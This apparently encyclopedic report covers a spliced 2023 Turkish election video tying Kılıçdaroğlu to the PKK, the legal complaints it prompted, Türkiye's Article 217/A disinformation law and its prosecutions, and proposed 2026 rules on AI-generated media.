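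Kılıçdaroğlu responded to the TRT interview on Twitter within hours, calling Erdoğan a "fraudulent video fabricator" and saying he was tired of being slandered. Former prime minister Ahmet Davutoğlu, an ally of Kılıçdaroğlu's, asked, "Does a Muslim tell lies?" By the following afternoon, "montaj" was the fourth-highest trending topic on Turkish Twitter, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2023). Altun, the presidency's communications director, did not address the editing in his reply. He criticised Kılıçdaroğlu for insulting the president and said the nation would hold anyone who did so to account, Turkish Minute (2023) reported.

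### Complaints and court orders

The CHP filed a criminal complaint against Erdoğan and whoever had made and spread the video on 23 May, about 20 days after the clip began circulating. The complaint alleged deceiving the people, deliberately spreading misleading information, forgery, slander and inciting hatred, according to Duvar English's *CHP files criminal complaint against Erdoğan over montage video*. Muharrem Erkek, the party's deputy chair for legal affairs, called the TRT remark a confession that Erdoğan had known the video was fabricated. He also argued that Erdoğan was giving the PKK publicity, and that Kılıçdaroğlu was the only party leader the group had tried to assassinate.

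The remark is incomplete evidence of intent because it shows what Erdoğan knew on 22 May, but not what he knew when he first played the clip on 7 May. The later showing is harder to excuse because fact-checkers had publicly explained the splice by then.

At least one private citizen, Oktay Avcu, also filed a criminal complaint against Erdoğan, at the courthouse in the southern province of Mersin. Police then detained him on the orders of the prosecutor's office that had received the complaint. Duvar English's *Turkish man detained after filing criminal complaint against Erdoğan*, which relies on the newspaper Cumhuriyet, gives no legal ground for the detention.

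Kılıçdaroğlu also sued Erdoğan for 1 million lira, then about $50,000, and promised to donate any award to a fund for educating the children of fallen soldiers. His lawyer, Celal Çelik, announced the suit on 25 May, three days before the run-off. No outcome is publicly known for either this suit or the CHP's complaint.

In one quick ruling, the Ankara 6th Penal Judgeship of Peace blocked access to a single Twitter post containing the video, on the ground that it attacked Kılıçdaroğlu's personal rights, according to Bianet's *Judge orders block on misleading video linking Kılıçdaroğlu to PKK*. Blocking one post could do little to limit the video's reach. By the time the CHP complained, the video had spread so widely that it was among Google's top suggested results for searches on Kılıçdaroğlu's name, the Alliance for Securing Democracy found.

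He later won a separate defamation case over June 2022 remarks in which Erdoğan linked him to terrorism and corruption. The court awarded him the symbolic 5 kuruş (a twentieth of a lira) he had asked for, according to Turkish Minute's *Former CHP leader wins defamation lawsuit against Erdoğan*. The ruling did not address whether the video was legal.

### Whether it changed votes

No known survey or experiment measured how many people believed the video or whether it changed their vote. Before the first round, experts gave AFP expectations that differed in emphasis. Suncem Koçer, a disinformation specialist at Koç University, thought disinformation in general was unlikely to sway the outcome and worried more about polarisation. Çavuş of Teyit said such videos could have a real impact on people with little training in media and digital tools. In its review after the election, Teyit called the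 influence of this kind of national-security content on voters uncertain.

The clip's effect is also hard to separate from that of other messages linking the opposition to terrorism. DFRLab identified the claim that terrorists supported the opposition as the dominant narrative of the first round. A doctored advertisement showed Kılıçdaroğlu promising to free Öcalan. Another video showed each ballot stamped for him loading a bullet into a cartridge under the logos of the PKK and other groups. A paid advertisement on Meta's platforms used a speech by the CHP's Istanbul chair, Canan Kaftancıoğlu, edited so that she seemed to include terrorist propagandists among those to whom she promised peace. In the original speech, she was accusing the government of such propaganda. A voter who turned against Kılıçdaroğlu over the PKK could have been influenced by any of these, or by years of speeches on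 the same theme.

On 7 May, the day of the Istanbul rally, people threw stones at a rally held by İmamoğlu, Kılıçdaroğlu's vice-presidential candidate, in the eastern city of Erzurum, and dozens were injured. Protesters shouted a slogan that called their opponents Öcalan's "bastards". DFRLab treats the attack as a consequence of the terrorism narrative, but nothing ties it to the edited video in particular.

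The audience at an AKP rally probably included few people the video could win over, but the live broadcast and social media may have carried it to undecided voters. Erdoğan won the run-off by 4.32 points. To decide the presidency by switching voters from one candidate to the other, the video would have had to switch at least 2.16% of those who voted, or more than a million people.

The election results also do not show whether his admission hurt him. Between the two rounds, Erdoğan's share rose by 2.64 points and Kılıçdaroğlu's by 2.96, but Oğan and İnce were no longer on the ballot, so their voters had to choose another candidate or stay at home.

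## The disinformation law and the proposals to regulate AI-generated media

The CHP's criminal complaint over the rally video alleged, among other offences, deliberately spreading misleading information. Parliament had created a crime of that kind seven months earlier, in Article 217/A of the Penal Code, and the CHP was already asking the Constitutional Court to annul it. The article covers false information regardless of how it was produced. By late 2026 the government was also planning rules specifically for AI-generated media.

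### What Article 217/A makes a crime

The AKP and its ally, the Nationalist Movement Party, introduced the bill in May 2022. Parliament adopted it on 13 October as Law No. 7418, and it took effect five days later, according to MLSA's *Censorship Law Cases* (2026), a report by the Media and Law Studies Association, which monitors trials and defends journalists. To convict someone under Article 217/A, a court must find that the person

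- spread false information publicly,
- did so on a matter of security at home or abroad, public order or general health,
- had the sole aim of making people anxious, afraid or panicked,
- and acted in a way that could disturb public peace.

The sentence is one to three years in prison. It rises by half, to a maximum of four and a half years, if the offender hid their identity or acted as part of an organisation's activities.

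Even the official translations differed on the law's scope. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Amendments to the Penal Code* (2022), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, set out two translations that the Turkish authorities had supplied within two weeks. The first listed "general well-being" among the subjects covered, which could cover almost anything, while the second listed "public health". The text registered in parliament referred to general health.

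The government told the Venice Commission that its main goal was to stop false information "designed to create a specific perception" and to make anonymous accounts traceable to real people. It also said that Germany, France and the United Kingdom had similar rules. But the Commission found that Germany's social media law, France's 2019 hate speech bill and Britain's draft Online Safety Bill all placed duties on platforms and had no provision for prosecuting individuals who spread false information. Britain did add a narrower offence of sending knowingly false, harmful messages when it passed its bill in 2023. Bekir Bozdağ, then justice minister, said that Article 217/A would apply only to posts aimed at disrupting social peace. His examples were Gezi, Kobani and Hendek, three episodes of mass protest or armed unrest between 2013 and 2016.

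Journalists' unions began calling the bill censorship the day after it was submitted. Yetkin Report (2022) argued that the bill made every social media user a potential criminal because it covered ordinary posts as well as journalism. According to MLSA, the Venice Commission concluded that Türkiye had shown no pressing need for a new offence, that prison was disproportionate and that self-censorship was a particular danger before an election. The commission advised parliament not to enact the article.

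### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Three CHP politicians, including Özgür Özel, and 132 other members of parliament challenged the article in the Constitutional Court. They argued that "false information" was too vague and that the state could already block websites and prosecute existing offences. They also said the sentence was long enough for courts to jail suspects before trial, which would frighten people into silence.

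The court rejected the application on 8 November 2023 by eight votes to six, according to Duvar English's *Turkish Constitutional Court rejects request to annul 'disinformation law'*. Özel, who had just become CHP leader, joined journalists outside the court and called the measure "really a censorship law".

The court published its reasoning on 23 February 2024. The majority found the article clear enough because all of its conditions must be met together. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Dismissing the Request for Annulment* (2024) explains that the accused must know the information is false, and that judges must support any finding of a risk to public peace with evidence or facts. The majority also held that false information adds nothing reasonable to public debate. According to MLSA, it accepted that the press need not prove a story as a prosecutor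 would, and that the offence does not cover information that turns out to be false only later.

Zühtü Arslan, the court's president, dissented. He wrote that the prison term was almost the only clear and predictable part of the provision, and that the provision would draw the state into deciding what is true. He noted that people who suppressed thought throughout history had justified themselves by appealing to truth. He also objected that the article punishes the possibility of a disturbance, even when no danger is imminent. The vice-president, Hasan Tahsin Gökcan, warned that courts could punish people who did not know their information was false.

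Gökcan and the majority disagree about the requirement that the accused acted knowingly. The article does not contain the word "knowingly". The majority inferred the requirement from the rest of the provision, so the protection depends on lower courts reading it the same way. A narrow reading would answer many of the critics' objections, but a prosecutor can open an investigation, and a judge can order detention, long before any court decides what the accused knew.

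### How prosecutors have used it

Kılıçdaroğlu was among the law's first targets. Within weeks of its passage, prosecutors acted against him for blaming Erdoğan's government for a "methamphetamine epidemic", Banet reported in an AFP article that Arab News published. It is unclear how the case ended, but it did not keep him off the ballot.

Sinan Aygül, president of a local journalists' association in the eastern province of Bitlis, was the first journalist jailed under the article. He had tweeted about an alleged sexual abuse case involving a government employee, then deleted the tweet and apologised. He spent eight days in pre-trial detention in December 2022 and received a ten-month sentence. After the Court of Cassation overturned the conviction, his acquittal became final in 2024.

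One case from the 2023 campaign concerned Merdan Yanardağ, editor-in-chief of the television channel TELE1. He said that a group planning to kill Kılıçdaroğlu had entered Türkiye from Georgia and might strike at a rally in Samsun. He named a fugitive businessman, Galip Öztürk, as the organiser and said that Öztürk hoped for a pardon in return. Kılıçdaroğlu wore a bulletproof vest at the rally. The prosecutor argued that a journalist as well known as Yanardağ could cause fear and panic. But the article also requires a motive, and Yanardağ said that he had trusted his source and wanted to inform the public. According to Bianet, the court acquitted him because it found no concrete evidence of criminal intent. MLSA's 2026 report lists a case against him in the same court as ongoing. That entry is probably outdated, though it could reflect an appeal or a second case.

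Prosecutors investigated 4,590 people in the law's first two years. MLSA counted at least 65 journalists in 93 investigations up to February 2025, or about one in seventy of the national total. Its report says more than 72% of defendants were journalists, but this figure comes from 39 hearings that its own observers attended, and the association specialises in press cases. Most of the others investigated were presumably ordinary social media users, and much less is known about what happened to them.

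Courts acquitted 19 of the people on MLSA's list of finished cases, including the president of the Istanbul Bar Association and ten of its board members, who were acquitted in January 2026. Eight others received deferred sentences, which stay off a person's criminal record unless they commit another offence within five years. They include Ömer Aras and Orhan Turan, two former leaders of the business association TÜSİAD, who were each sentenced to more than 15 months in March 2026. The report's summary states that every concluded case against a journalist ended in acquittal, but its table lists a deferred ten-month sentence for Yüsra Batıhan, who had reported on the February 2023 earthquakes.

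Police detained three journalists in November 2024 over reports that the prosecutor leading the investigation into the so-called Newborn Gang had lost that post. The journalists had reported posts by İrem Çiçek, a lawyer in the case. One of them, Dinçer Gökçe, said his newsroom had quickly contacted the Justice Ministry and published its statement. A court acquitted all three in January 2026, 14 months later, but gave Çiçek a deferred ten-month sentence, according to Expression Interrupted's *Journalists acquitted of "spreading false information"* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors must separately prove knowledge that the story was false, intent to cause panic and a concrete risk to public peace. The acquittals are compatible with the Constitutional Court's strict reading of the law, but the journalists still had to stand trial.

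Erkan Saka, an academic, told Wired in May 2023 that he had not seen the authorities use the law against anyone pro-government, but this was one person's impression after seven months of the law. The cases MLSA has monitored since then mostly involve critics of the state, but MLSA defends such people and is therefore more likely to follow their trials.

### Twitter's restrictions before the vote

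Law No. 7418 also tightened the rules for social media companies. A platform that refuses even one demand to remove content or hand over user information can lose up to 90% of its bandwidth and face a six-month advertising ban, according to a November 2023 joint statement, *Turkey*, by the International Press Institute and four other groups. Fines can reach 3% of global income.

On the eve of the first round, Twitter blocked several accounts at the government's request. Elon Musk, then the company's chief executive, said that otherwise all Turkish users might have lost access. The threat was credible because the government had blocked Twitter in February after the earthquakes. Critics replied that the company had helped censor the opposition. Wired does not name the accounts, give the legal basis for the request, or link the accounts to a deepfake. The episode shows that the state could get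 accounts restricted within days, but the only known court order over the rally video blocked one post.

### The plans for AI-generated media

Members of parliament have introduced AI bills since 2024, and parliament has held an inquiry into the technology. In November 2026 the Justice Ministry was still considering the basic measures as new proposals, which suggests that none of the bills had produced a general law on deepfakes.

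Some narrower rules are already in force. A Trade Ministry regulation in effect since 1 August 2026 covers misleading advertising, including promotions made with AI, according to Gazete Vatan's *Yeni dönem 1 Ağustos'ta başlıyor! Yapay zekâ yüzleri gizlenemeyecek* (2026). TRT Haber's *Sosyal medyada yeni dönem* describes a duty on content creators to label AI characters and a crackdown on hidden advertising. These consumer protection rules would not have applied to a sex tape or a rally.

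The wider plans are part of the 13th Judicial Reform Package, the next in a series of bills that each change many laws. On 17 November 2026, the journalist Gamze Erdoğan reported in the newspaper Türkiye that the Justice Ministry was preparing rules against crimes committed with AI (*Adalet Bakanlığı devrede! Sahte görüntüye gerçek ceza yolda*, 2026). In the article, the lawyer Oğuz Demir called for a separate offence of making fake images or recordings of people without their consent. Prosecutors currently generally have to show that a fake served some other crime, such as fraud or blackmail.

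That evening Haber's *Deepfake suçlarına yeni düzenleme! İzinsiz görüntü ve ses üretmek suç sayılacak* (2026) presented the new offence and a labelling duty as settled. The next day Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* reported, citing ministry sources, that both were under consideration. The ministry was also considering age limits for AI tools, which would be hard to enforce because most services operate internationally. The article gives cybercrime and fraud as the reasons for the plans and does not mention the 2023 election.

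The timetable has already slipped. In September the justice minister, Akın Gürlek, expected the package to reach parliament in October, according to Üner's *13. YARGI PAKETİ MADDELERİ SON DAKİKA 2026* (2026). Habertürk's *13. Yargı Paketi ne zaman çıkacak, Meclis'e geldi mi?* (2026) reported that by 22 November the plan was to submit it after the budget talks. Announced measures can also be dropped before a package passes. Gürlek had announced identity checks for social media users, but parliament left them out of the 12th package, which it passed on 16 July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament passes judicial reform bill after revisions*.

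### Testing the rules on the 2023 cases

The table shows how the existing offence and the two proposals apply to the İnce images, the rally video and the cloned-voice clip of Kılıçdaroğlu speaking English. The results for the proposals are provisional because their wording could still change.

| Item | Article 217/A (in force) | Duty to label AI content (proposed) | Offence of faking a person without consent (proposed) |
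|---|---|---|---|
| İnce images | Unlikely to apply | Applies only if someone made them with AI | Probably applies if they are fake |
| Rally video | Unlikely to apply | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| English clip | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |

Under Article 217/A, a prosecutor in the İnce case would first have to prove that the images were false, which nobody has publicly done. The article's subject requirement would also be hard to meet, since a candidate's sex life is not a matter of security or health, and calling it a matter of public order would be a stretch. Whoever spread the images more likely wanted to humiliate İnce or change the race than to cause panic. The offences reported in the investigation, such as blackmail and violation of privacy, fit the case much better.

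The rally video comes closer. It gave a false impression about the PKK, which is plainly a security matter, and fact-checkers had explained the splice by the time Erdoğan replayed it. It arguably put public peace at risk, since people stoned a rival's rally during the campaign, although nothing links that attack to the clip. The case would probably fail on motive. Erdoğan was trying to win votes, and even if he wanted to frighten people into voting for him, fear was not his *sole* aim. The same is true of almost all election disinformation. A court that ignored the word "sole" could convict him, but it could also convict many journalists and opposition politicians.

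Article 105 of the constitution also makes it harder to prosecute a sitting president under any of these rules. Three-fifths of parliament must first vote for an investigation, and Erdoğan's alliance held a majority.

A labelling duty for AI content would not cover the rally video, because an editor made it by joining two real recordings. The duty might even have made the clip more convincing, if viewers had learned to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. In the İnce case, the duty would apply only if someone used AI, which no examination has established. A person trying to destroy a candidate would not add a label, so the duty's practical value would be to give platforms a clear reason to remove unlabelled fakes. The disclaimer from the English clip's maker did not stop viewers from believing the viral copies. A label would have to be part of the picture or sound to survive copying.

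The consent offence suits the İnce images best. It would protect a person's face and voice without requiring proof of panic or a threat to public peace. Prosecutors would still have to show that the images were fake and, if the final text covers only AI, that they were made with AI. If the images were secret recordings of İnce, the existing privacy offences would apply.

Whether the proposed offence would cover the rally video depends largely on its wording. A Haber describes an offence of producing fake images or sound from someone's face or voice, while Hürriyet Daily News refers more broadly to depicting people without their consent. Kılıçdaroğlu did not agree to appear beside Karayılan, so a broad version without an AI requirement could cover the video's editor. Read literally, though, it would also cover news photographers. In both reports, the offence is making the material. Erdoğan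 showed the clip, but there is no evidence that he made it, so the offence would also have to cover knowing distribution to apply to him.

A French law of 2018, which is on the government's own list of foreign models, takes a different approach. It allows an emergency procedure during election campaigns to stop false claims that are likely to distort the vote, if someone is spreading them online deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means. The procedure applies whether or not the claims involve AI. Emre Kızılkaya, a journalism researcher, told Wired that pro-government trolls and bots had spread the rally video to tens of millions of views. The French procedure addresses that kind of campaign, but it would not have stopped the live television broadcast. In Türkiye it would also give more power over campaign speech to courts that the opposition already distrusts.

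### Finding the poster and protecting satire

These rules help little unless investigators can identify the person responsible. For the rally video, they could have started with the newspaper Yeni Akit, which published it on 1 May, according to Wired. The İnce images spread through accounts whose owners hid or disputed their identities. Article 217/A adds half to the sentence for anonymity, but that does not help investigators identify the offender.

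Investigators would have to ask the platform for the account's email address, phone number and connection records, and then match these to a person. The threat of throttling gives the platform a strong reason to comply. Its exact duties may have changed since 2023, because parliament amended the social media rules again in 2026, as Kaya notes in *The Turkish Internet Law*, an unofficial translation. A careful user can supply a disposable email address and connect through another country. Identity checks would make this kind of evasion harder, but they would also expose whistleblowers and government critics. Even a name may not be enough, since the court in the İnce case rejected the indictment for lack of evidence although prosecutors had identified an account owner.

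Article 217/A contains no exception for satire or journalism. A satirist who wants to amuse people lacks the required motive, and so does a reporter who believes a story, but both may have to argue this at trial. The consent offence poses a greater risk to satire, because politicians rarely consent to being mocked. Without an exception, it would cover 140journos' picture of a retired Erdoğan, and it would apply more easily to the well-meant English clip than to the rally video. Limiting the offence to sexual fakes and fakes made with intent to deceive would remove most of this problem, and an explicit exception for reporting would let fact-checkers show a fake to debunk it. The November reports mention no such limits.
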